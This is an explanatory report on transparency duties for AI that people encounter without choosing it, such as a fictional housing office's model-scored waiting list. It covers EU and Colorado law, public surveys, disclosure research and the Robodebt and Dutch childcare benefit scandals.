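# Transparency duties for AI that people do not choose

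## AI that people encounter without choosing it

A transparency duty for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal or contractual obligation to tell someone that an organisation uses an AI system, what the system does, how well it performs, or what part it played in a decision. Most thinking about such duties assumes a customer who reads the information and then picks a product. But much AI is *embedded AI*, which is built into a product, service or workplace system and which the people it affects did not select and may not notice. An employer's shift planner, a bank's loan software or a city's housing list can contain it, and the people affected are not offered a choice of systems.

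### One applicant's file

A fictional city housing office has about forty subsidised flats to let each month and several thousand people waiting. A woman applies for a two-bedroom flat. She fills in an online form, uploads her wage slips and a doctor's letter about her son's asthma, and explains in a free-text box why the family has to move.

A housing officer opens an applicant's file in case-management software that the city bought years ago. Since a routine update, the software has shown a column headed "suggested priority". To fill it, the software sends the applicant's free-text answers and her doctor's letter, along with a page of written instructions, over the internet to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. Another company runs the model, which returns a two-line summary and a number between 0 and 100. The software sorts the waiting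 list by that number, and the officer works down from the top. The flats run out before the officer reaches the applicant's name, and she gets a letter regretting that the office cannot offer her a home this month.

Several organisations helped produce that letter, and each knows a different part of how it came about. The *model developer*, the company that made the language model, knows how it trained the model and how the model performs on general tests. It sees requests arriving from a business account, but it may not know that they concern housing, and it never learns who got a flat.

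The *supplier* is the company that sells the finished system. Its staff wrote the instructions, chose which parts of the file to send and decided how the number determines a place in the queue. They know little about what went into the model, and they can't tell whether the officers treat the number as a hint or a cut-off.

The housing office is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system on or for other people. It knows its allocation rules and who got the flats, and it receives the complaints. But it may well not know that a language model fills the new column, because the city's procurement staff signed the contract before the feature existed. These staff are the *buyer*, the people in a deployer who choose and contract for a system.

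The applicant is the *affected person*, someone whose treatment depends partly on a system's output, whether or not they use the system. She does not know about the column, the number or the two companies, but she knows her own circumstances better than anyone else in the chain. She would immediately notice if the summary wrongly attributed the asthma to her and left out the boy, but nobody shows it to her.

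People affected by an AI system may get information about it through an *intermediary*, which is a regulator, auditor, journalist, union or advocacy group that reads disclosures and acts for them. For example, a tenants' association that obtained the supplier's instructions would be an intermediary.

This report refers repeatedly to two laws, the European Union's AI Act and a Colorado statute that takes effect in January 2027. They use different terms for the same parties.

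| Party | In the housing case | In the EU AI Act | In Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Company that makes the language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer, but only in some cases |
| Supplier | Software company | Provider | Developer |
| Deployer | Housing office | Deployer | Deployer |
| Affected person | Applicant | Affected person | Consumer |

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a company that makes a component is a developer if it designs, markets or contracts for that component to go into a system that influences important decisions about people, but not if others build the component into such a system without its actual knowledge. So whether the maker of the language model owes anybody documentation may depend on what it knows about its customer's customers.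 Colorado's regulators have also addressed the companies in the middle. Their draft rules of August 2026 extended obligations to "midstream developers", as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) reported.

### How far people notice embedded AI

Gallup, a polling company, and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, surveyed 3,975 US adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024. Gallup (2025) drew them from a panel recruited by random telephone dialling and address sampling, so nobody could volunteer to join, and reported a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. When asked whether they had used any AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. When shown a list of six kinds of AI-enabled product, 99% reported using at least one that week. The first finding in Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing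 It* is that 64% of Americans don't realise they use AI, a figure that combines the 50% who said no with the 14% who weren't sure.

The results therefore depend on which products Gallup listed: weather apps and sites (87% had used one), streaming services (83%), online shopping (82%), social media (81%), navigation apps (81%) and virtual assistants such as Alexa or Siri (50%). Gallup counted all six as AI, which it defined as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Someone who checked the forecast and answered "no" may have been unaware of the AI behind it, or may define AI more narrowly than Gallup does. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

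Virtual assistants allow a stricter test, since few people would deny that a machine that answers spoken questions is AI. Of those who said they had used no AI that week, 35% had used an assistant, as had 47% of those who weren't sure. About 24% of all adults had therefore used an assistant without reporting any use of AI, which is nearly half of everyone who had used one. The 24% figure is well below 64%, but it is harder to dispute.

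All six products are things people open for themselves. The list had no hiring tool, benefits system or waiting list, so neither number applies to the housing applicant. If people miss the AI in an app they use every morning, it seems likely that they would also miss it in a system an office uses out of their sight, but Gallup did not test that. People on low incomes are the ones who apply for subsidised housing, and only 30% of people in households earning under $60,000 a year reported using AI, compared with 45% of those in households earning $120,000 or more. That gap could reflect less use or less recognition among people in lower-income households, probably some of both.

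Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. It found that 36% thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, 30% between once a day and several times a week, and 34% less often. About two thirds of adults therefore now report contact with AI at least several times a week. Gallup's figure was also 36%, but it covered any use in a week. Although the wording differs too much for a clean comparison, people seem to recognise AI more often than they did in 2024.

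Pew also asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%) and generative AI or language models (6%). Search engines had the lowest share that Pew listed, at 3%, and no category for systems that score, rank or screen people reached that level. An applicant who reads on the city's website that the housing office "uses AI" may therefore picture a chatbot and, since she never used one, conclude that the sentence does not apply to her.

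Both surveys record what people believe about their own contact with AI. Neither team asked respondents whether they knew of a decision about them that involved AI, and most people would have no way to answer.

### Three ways of having no choice

Most disclosure rests on an idea from consumer protection. Sellers publish a fact about their product, such as the sugar in a cereal or the interest rate on a loan, and buyers use it to compare products and choose the better one. Sellers respond to lost sales by improving their products, which also benefits people who never read labels. For AI, the equivalent would be people comparing models or services and leaving the bad ones.

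**The person could leave but does not know about the AI.** A shopper buys from a site without knowing that AI decides which goods appear first, and could easily switch to a rival site. The first link in the chain, knowing about the AI, is missing, and a *notice* (a statement, before or during use, that an organisation is using AI) could supply it. The consumer-choice idea fits embedded AI best in this case. But the shopper still needs a rival that does things differently. If every large site sorts its goods with AI, a label on each gives the shopper nothing to compare.

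**The person knows but cannot leave.** A claimant reads in a letter that the benefits office uses AI to check claims, but there is no other benefits office to go to. A call-centre worker learns in training that software scores every call. She could resign, but she would lose her wages. Neither can act on the information as a customer would. They also put no pressure on the supplier, because its customer is the office or the employer. If an unhappy claimant gives up, the supplier loses nothing and the benefits office saves money, whereas a shop loses money when a customer walks out.

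Lawmakers can give people a way out where the market offers none. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, require businesses either to let people opt out of automated processing for significant decisions or to let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The requirement does not cover tools used solely to assess whether a job applicant can do the work, provided they do so without unlawful discrimination. It also does not cover systems that leave the decision to a human who understands the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to depart from it. A housing office in California would not be covered anyway, because the regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use.

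**The person is judged by a system they never use.** Examples are the housing applicant and the job-seeker whose CV a program ranks at the bottom. The housing applicant fills in a form and later receives a letter. She sees no interface where a label could appear and has no account to close. Being able to compare systems would not help her either, because she is looking for a flat, not better waiting-list software.

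The city's buyer, by contrast, did have a choice, and looked at rival products, asked for prices and picked one. A disclosure meant to inform that choice would have been useful to the buyer, and the applicant has to live with whatever the buyer overlooked. Telling her about the ranking now would leave her, like the claimant, aware of the system but unable to avoid it. She might still use the knowledge to correct a mistake or to complain, even with nowhere else to go.

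### The two laws and their dates

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Its strictest general duties concern *high-risk systems*, which are systems used for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit or public benefits, or in certain regulated products. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported. The notice duties in Article 50 largely kept their original start date. The only deferral there is for the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

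| Date | What starts to apply under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most Article 50 duties, including telling people that they are interacting with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

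According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk duties for listed uses only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Suppose that the fictional city is in the EU and that ranking people for subsidised housing counts as a public-benefits use, which seems likely. Since August 2026, visitors who chat with a bot on the city's website have had a right to know that it is a bot. But the high-risk duties may not apply until 2030 to the software that ranked the woman's file.

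In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained that it was complex, and he set up a working group to revise it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, conceding that the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive". The 2024 law never took effect, and Polis signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law replaces the duty of care with notices, explanations after unfavourable decisions and a right to human review, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

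The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs, such as rankings and scores, that materially influence important decisions. These decisions include "the lease or purchase of residential real estate" and "essential government services and public benefits", although Davis Wright Tremaine's list of them omits housing. A city would still have to check whether it is a "person doing business in Colorado", because the definition of a deployer depends on that phrase.

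The detailed rules, which the attorney general must adopt before 1 January, were still unsettled as the start date approached. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) ran from a first draft on 11 August to a public hearing on 26 October. A revised draft on 6 October kept the January date. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only an assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this would bind nobody later.

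The other is a lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 law as unconstitutional. The federal government joined on xAI's side. On 27 April the court, with the state's agreement, ordered the attorney general not to enforce that law or any replacement passed in the same session. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the order bars enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case runs. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine expected it by 11 June, counting from the governor's signature instead. The docket showed no such request as of 16 November.

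The law can therefore start on time and go unenforced for a while. If the attorney general adopts the rules on the last day of December, xAI can file as late as 28 January, and the court will rule some time after that. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, because the legislature ruled out private lawsuits under it. The order applies based on when a violation occurs, so, as worded, it would protect a deployer that sends no notices in January from enforcement over those missing notices even after the court rules.

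## Deciding who should receive the information

Whoever drafts a transparency duty has to decide who will receive the information, and that choice affects how it can be used. The city's buyer could use a page of facts about the waiting-list software to reject the product, and a tenants' association could take the same page to a newspaper, but the applicant might not know what to do with it. Research on disclosure in other fields, such as restaurant inspections and factory pollution, helps explain why some recipients can use information and others can't.

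### From a published fact to a changed practice

Governments often require companies or agencies to publish specific facts in a standard format, hoping to reduce a specific risk. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil named this *targeted transparency*. It differs from freedom-of-information law, which opens up government in general. Their book *Full Disclosure* (2007) compares eighteen targeted transparency policies, fifteen in the United States and three international. Some were costly failures and others clearly worked. The successful ones gave people facts they wanted at a time and place where they could act on them.

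Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe the route from a published fact to a changed practice as an "action cycle". For example, a shopper choosing a new car in the United States sees its fuel-economy label, and understands it because it shows how the car compares with others. She weighs fuel cost along with price and safety, and picks the more efficient model. The manufacturer notices that its less efficient models sell badly, works out why, and improves them. If any step fails, the label changes nothing. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 failed at the step from understanding to action. The colours were easy to understand, but people did not know what to do differently when the level rose, and many came to ignore the alerts.

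The cycle can be turned into a test for any proposed recipient of information about embedded AI:

1. Does accurate information reach this recipient in time to use it?
2. Can the recipient understand it?
3. Can the recipient act on it?
4. Does that action give the organisation behind the system a reason to change, in a direction that helps the people affected?

A single "no" breaks the chain, except that disclosers sometimes change before anyone reacts. When US law required chemical companies to publish their toxic emissions, some cut their emissions before the public and the press had responded. Weil and colleagues report similar behaviour by water agencies that had to disclose contaminants. So the prospect of criticism can have some effect on its own, provided the discloser believes that an informed critic exists.

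Organisations can respond to disclosure rules in unhelpful ways. Hospitals that had to publish some patient-safety figures had a reason to turn away high-risk patients, who would have made the figures look worse. Food companies in the United States responded to a sesame-labelling rule by listing sesame on the labels of more products, since they were unlikely to be penalised for over-reporting. An employer that has to publish how often its hiring software rejects older applicants might respond by advertising jobs where older people won't look.

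### Evidence from restaurants, menus and privacy policies

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants on 16 January 1998, with cards on the premises showing the latest inspection result. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in the county with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, to separate the effect of the grades from statewide changes. They also used digestive illnesses unrelated to food, such as ulcers, as a control, because cleaner kitchens should not affect them. They found that inspection scores rose, diners became more attentive to hygiene, and admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

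Nearly thirty jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grading since then. *Full Disclosure* treated Los Angeles as the model of how disclosure should work. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates over adopting grades that they identified. They had planned to build on that result in a randomised trial for Seattle and the surrounding county, and went back to the data when their calculations suggested that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect.

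Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to twenty-six. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When the researchers applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had never changed their grading, they got the same "effect". The effect also disappeared once they corrected the model, which had assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles.

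Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They wrote that the fall in admissions in Los Angeles is pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began four years before the first grade card. The challenge from Ho and colleagues doesn't prove that grades have no effect on health, either. A few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, and Ho and colleagues concede that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners' behaviour. So there is reasonable evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the grades, but no good evidence about whether fewer people fell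 ill.

Diners can respond to hygiene scores because there is usually another restaurant nearby. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with Yelp and the City of San Francisco to post the scores on the review site, where people were already choosing a place to eat. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to receive another.

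Even a simple grade is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. The Transparency Policy Project, which the *Full Disclosure* team founded, notes evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York.

Calorie counts on menus also reach people at the moment of choice, with weaker results. Elbel and colleagues (2009) collected receipts from 1,156 adults at fast-food restaurants in low-income neighbourhoods before and after New York City required the counts, with Newark as a comparison. About 28% of those who saw the counts said the information had influenced them, but the researchers detected no change in the calories people bought. Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen (2011) analysed over 100 million Starbucks transactions and found that calories per transaction fell by 6%, from 247 to 232. A Cochrane review of calorie labelling by Clarke and colleagues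 (2025) put the average reduction at 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. People in Elbel's study reported an influence that didn't show up in their receipts, which suggests that asking people whether they found an AI notice useful won't reveal whether they acted on it.

Privacy policies fail to inform most people because hardly anyone has time to read them. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) found that the median policy among 75 popular websites was 2,514 words long, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. It estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. For the 221 million Americans then online, that came to about 54 billion hours a year. Each policy might be reasonable by itself, but nobody who writes one is responsible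 for the total reading time.

### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider concluded from such evidence that the whole method was a "spectacular failure". They were criticizing disclosures meant to help laypeople make unfamiliar and complex decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or consenting to surgery. These disclosures work only if lawmakers pick the right facts, disclosers present them properly, and people read them, understand them and decide better as a result. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that few disclosures meet all these conditions. People don't want to become experts in every transaction and would rather have advice than data. Simplifying the form helps little when the decision itself is complicated. Mandating disclosure also lets lawmakers appear to act at almost no cost to the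 budget, and they may put off a rule that would have protected people better.

One reply is that some of these policies work, and that the failures have identifiable causes. *Full Disclosure* began sceptically and ended with a list of what the durable systems had in common: strong groups representing users of the information, benefits for at least some disclosers, and content that people could understand. In a 2023 essay on AI, Graham added that success can take decades. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham points out that the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first provide for standardised reports and left out railroads and banks. The laws grew stronger because investors, accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on them.

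Those accountants and rating agencies also suggest another reply to the objection that people don't read disclosures: the general public need not be the reader. Few shareholders study a company's accounts, but analysts do, and the share price reflects what they find. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* (2012) similarly proposed that health departments release their detailed restaurant inspection data, so that intermediaries could check whether the grades meant anything and explain their findings to diners. The objection is therefore strong against a duty to inform housing applicants in detail but weak against a duty to inform an auditor.

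Intermediaries don't solve everything, though. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that make AI companies describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013 and parts of the EU AI Act. It identifies three "disclosure fallacies", the first of which is a gap between a law's purpose and the facts it requires companies to disclose. Someone who wants to know whether a model's training data included her personal information would need to be able to query the data, which no current policy provides for. A general statement that the data contain personal information doesn't answer her question.

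The next gap is between the duty and its enforcement. Advocates of AI transparency often cite food labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how the United States enforces their accuracy. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random samples to check labels, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labelling. An intermediary who relies on a false label will mislead everyone who relies on the intermediary, which is why the four-question test starts with accurate information.

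Publishing disclosures does not necessarily change anyone's behaviour. If every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can collect, a careful reader of the disclosures has no better model to switch to. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to the public, and giving a named agency the money and powers to enforce disclosure requirements.

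### What each recipient can do

The table applies the test to the people who might receive information about a system like the city's waiting-list software.

| Recipient | Needs | Can do | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Notice that a system is in use, the facts it used about her, the reason for the result, somewhere to complain | Correct a mistake, appeal, complain, go to an intermediary | Other people's results to compare with hers, technical knowledge, another office to go to |
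| Workers' representatives | What the software measures, how managers use the scores, error rates for different groups of staff | Pool members' experiences, bargain, bring a collective grievance | Technical staff, often a legal right to the documents, members in many workplaces |
| Buyer | Test results on cases like the deployer's own, known weaknesses, warning of new features | Refuse, negotiate terms, turn a feature off, change supplier | A way to check the supplier's figures, a strong reason to look for harm to applicants |
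| Auditor | Access to the system, records of inputs and results | Measure errors across thousands of cases | Power to compel changes, independence if the supplier or deployer pays |
| Regulator | The same records, complaints, the deployer's legal reasoning | Demand documents, order changes, impose fines | Staff, AI expertise, sometimes distance from the government it supervises |
| Journalists and advocacy groups | A list of systems in use, contracts, overall results, people willing to talk | Find patterns, publish, support lawsuits | Access to anything confidential, money for long investigations |

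Suppose the city publishes the sentence "We use AI to help manage housing applications". The applicant may never see it. If she does, she can't tell from it whether the software treated her properly, and it gives her nothing to act on. A statement of the facts the software recorded about her would be more useful, because she could spot a mistake and ask an officer to correct it. But she still wouldn't know if the software had made the same mistake with hundreds of other applicants.

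The buyer does best on the first three questions, at least until the city signs the contract, because the supplier has to provide the information it asks for to win the business. The buyer is weak on the last question because it acts for the housing office and not for applicants. The office may be satisfied with software that clears the queue quickly, even if it puts the wrong families at the top. The buyer should therefore read the test results, but somebody outside the office has to be able to see them too.

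EU law already favours oversight bodies over individuals. Söderlund's doctoral thesis at Lund University, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (2025), compared what the data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act offer each group. Authorities get extensive access, while individuals get some rights, which are too limited to secure lawful and ethical AI on their own. Söderlund concludes that enforcement depends mainly on the authorities, and that much depends on whether they have the resources, the independence from politics and industry, and the will to use what they receive.

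### Who exposed the harm in two benefits scandals

Australia and the Netherlands both used automated systems against people who received public benefits, and in both countries the harm went on for years before the government admitted it. The cases are useful here because official inquiries later reconstructed who had known what, although neither system resembled a modern language model.

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Where it lacked details, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, and truthfully claimed benefits while out of work in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen when she earned nothing. The agency then sent her a demand for repayment and left her to prove that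 it was wrong. The press called the scheme Robodebt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

The recipients noticed the errors first, because they knew what they had earned. From the end of 2016, volunteers collected their accounts on a website called Not My Debt, and journalists reported them. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against government, criticised the scheme's unclear letters but did not settle whether the averaging was lawful. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, began ruling that averages could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the government did not appeal, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases.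 The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for one recipient, Deanna Amato.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging would not comply with the law. It also found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had looked into the scheme and missed its central defect, partly because it depended on the departments for information. Recipients never received a plain account of the calculation, although it can be explained in one sentence.

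In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having misused childcare benefits. A parent who could not document a small part of their costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. The tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to choose which claims staff should examine. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials' suspicion of whole groups of parents also caused much of the harm, as did a harsh reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

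Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began contesting decisions in 2014 for parents who used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families in a 2017 report. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then investigated, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Parents who asked for their own files had received pages of blacked-out text. The finding about nationality came from the data protection authority, which could inspect the system.

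The two scandals are evidence against relying on a single recipient, though they can't show how often such harm stays hidden, since both came to light. The people affected had evidence that no official had collected, but each of them held only a piece of it. Lawyers, volunteers and journalists assembled the pieces, and it took courts or investigators with legal powers to obtain the internal records. Disclosure only to regulators would have left out the people who raised the alarm in both countries.

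### When, to whom and in what form

Some organisations will insist on secrecy, and lawmakers need a way to tell sound reasons from excuses. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) offers one. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has its own interests and knows things the principal can't easily check. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that design, buy or use decision systems as its agents, including private ones that are legally barred from discriminating. Such an organisation may invest too little in accuracy, or work hardest on the mistakes that would embarrass it. It also decides what to reveal about its own work, so its arguments for secrecy deserve some suspicion.

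Cofone and Strandburg's test begins with information they consider safe to publish for any important decision system: how results differ between groups, and the *error profile*, which records how often the system makes each kind of mistake. They define mistakes from the affected person's side, so a false positive is a benefit that someone should not have received, and a false negative is a benefit wrongly denied. Finding the "right" answers to compare against takes work, but a deployer can approximate them by having people closely review a sample of cases. Cofone and Strandburg would count it against an organisation if it could produce no error profile at all, and think policymakers might well ban the system's continued use.

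What must be disclosed next depends on the profile. If both kinds of error are rare in every group, the public has little need to supervise the design, and usually little reason to fear disclosure either. If both are common, the organisation has probably neglected the design, and full disclosure is nearly always right. Most of the difficulty lies in between. There a marked imbalance between the two kinds of error, or a marked difference between groups, creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation can rebut by justifying the pattern. An average can hide such a difference. In their example a system is wrong 10% of the time overall, yet it is right for 97% of one group and only 65% of another. (For the figures to fit, the second group would have to be about 22% of the cases.)

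For the waiting list, suppose that officers re-read 200 files without seeing the software's number and pick out the 40 most urgent. The software's top 40 contains only 28 of these, so it has passed over 12 families who should have had a flat and put 12 others in their place. These two counts always match because the number of flats is fixed, so comparing the two kinds of error reveals very little about a queue, though it is useful for checking a benefits system. Comparing groups still works. If 10 of the 40 urgent families had written their answers in a second language and the software missed 8 of them, it overlooked 80% of those families but only 4 of the other 30, or 13%. The city would have to explain that difference or open the system to closer inspection.

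Cofone and Strandburg regard disclosure to the public as the gold standard. When publication would do harm, or when the material means nothing without expertise, they turn to independent auditors, expert agencies, courts that can order the parties to keep documents confidential, and trusted representatives such as unions or public-interest groups. These recipients act on others' behalf but have interests of their own, so it matters who pays the auditor, and a group's representatives might need a legal duty of loyalty to its members.

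The form of disclosure can also vary by recipient. An organisation might publish a general description of the system, its data sources, its intended uses and its test results, while letting an auditor see the code. Cofone and Strandburg favour disclosure in stages, in which organisations must provide a basic set of facts from the start and face demands for more if there are problems in those facts.

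### Gaming and trade secrets

The most common argument against telling affected people how a system works is that they will game it. Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, makes a careful version of this argument in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026). He separates "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which shows the criteria to the people being evaluated. After people learned how credit scores worked, an industry grew up to raise scores without making anyone more creditworthy, and much the same happened with search rankings. Talbert thinks operational transparency is risky when people have strong incentives to beat the system, can work out how their inputs affect it, and are judged by a measure that differs from the outcome it stands for.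 In such cases he would give the details only to regulators, auditors and vetted researchers.

The waiting list seems to meet all three conditions. Applicants badly want a flat, advice on what to write would spread quickly, and a number from a language model is at best a rough measure of need. On Talbert's view, the city should keep its criteria from applicants, though he accepts that they should be told that an algorithm was involved and what general categories of information it used, and that they should have a real way to challenge the decision.

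Cofone and Strandburg answer that the risk of gaming depends on which fact is disclosed, and that it is serious only when four conditions hold together. The system's measure must be loose enough to manipulate, the disclosed fact must concern something people can change, changing it must be worth their while, and the change must improve their result without making them more eligible. Learning that the agency averaged annual income would not have let anyone game Robodebt, because people cannot change what they earned last year. The applicant's wage slips and number of children are similarly hard to manipulate. But she can reword her free-text answer in a minute, so there is a case for showing the supplier's exact instructions to the model only to an auditor.

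Some of what looks like gaming would improve the model's decisions. If the model overlooks a child's illness unless the parent mentions it in her first sentence, a parent who learns this and moves the asthma to the top is correcting the model's error. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore make the organisation explain why cheating is more likely than correction, and would ask whether a better measure could remove the temptation to cheat. They admit that disclosure can backfire because people with more money and better advice may exploit it first, and that a secret, gameable measure is sometimes the best available option.

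The two sides still disagree about whom to trust when regulators fail. Talbert's article in The Regulatory Review proposes stronger audit powers, compulsory reports to regulators about disparities, and rights of challenge. He argues that public disclosure would only shift enforcement to people who are not accountable for the results. I think Robodebt is evidence against his view, at least for government systems, because the departments misled the Ombudsman, who had the authority to investigate. But it only supports publishing harmless facts, such as the averaging rule, and Talbert might not object to that.

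Suppliers more often cite trade secrecy. The accepted justification is that competitors would otherwise copy an innovation before its inventor had recovered the cost. Cofone and Strandburg find this weak when a government builds or commissions its own system, because the public has already paid for the development. The argument is stronger for a standard product sold to many customers, like the city's case-management software. Even then, it justifies keeping only the design secret, since a rival can't rebuild a product from its error rates.

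A market encourages good products only if customers can judge quality, and a housing office may use ranking software for years without learning whether it ranks people correctly. If the supplier can hide the software's error rates as well as its code, it can recover its investment even if the software doesn't work. The city could keep the supplier's instructions to the model confidential but publish the error rates itself, and let an auditor read the instructions if the rates were too high.

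## Finding the AI and deciding what counts

The housing office cannot publish error rates for a feature it does not know it has. Anyone with a transparency duty therefore has to find the AI first, and large organisations are often bad at this because much of their AI bypasses the staff who check new software.

### How AI gets in unnoticed

In a textbook public purchase, a city publishes its requirements, suppliers send proposals, a committee scores them and lawyers negotiate a contract. Someone could ask about AI at any of these stages. To learn what happens in practice, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies that the cities would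 share. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so they relied on others to supply it.

Cities often acquired AI without a tender. City rules let employees spend small sums on a government payment card at their own discretion, and one procurement director explained that such thresholds use price as a proxy for a project's risk. Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5, and many chatbots are free. Companies and universities also donate tools, as when the data company Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software. A city can instead "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated, usually without adding terms of its own.

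An IT director whom the researchers call Adrian said his department had little control over purchases below a certain sum and might not even see them. He recalled an employee who had used a free AI transcription tool that lacked a proper way to get consent for data collection, which risked passing residents' information to the company behind it. When staff sign up for free services like this with their own accounts, there is no payment to trace.

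The housing office's feature instead arrived in an update, under a contract that nobody reopened. Two interviewees described suppliers that refused to let the city opt out of new AI features, and six had struggled to switch off AI in software that the city could not do without. Another city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because of its AI notetaker.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal tenders. Their interviews can't establish the proportion, because nobody counted the purchases and the interviewees mostly work in the departments that informal purchases bypass. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large cities. Smaller cities have fewer specialists, so I doubt they keep better track of their AI.

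An office that knows about its AI can still miss a change of model, because the officer sees the same column on the same screen. The supplier can replace the language model behind the housing software by editing a setting, and eventually has to, because developers retire old versions. Some developers also offer a general model name that always leads to the newest version. If the supplier uses that name, the model can change without the supplier doing anything.

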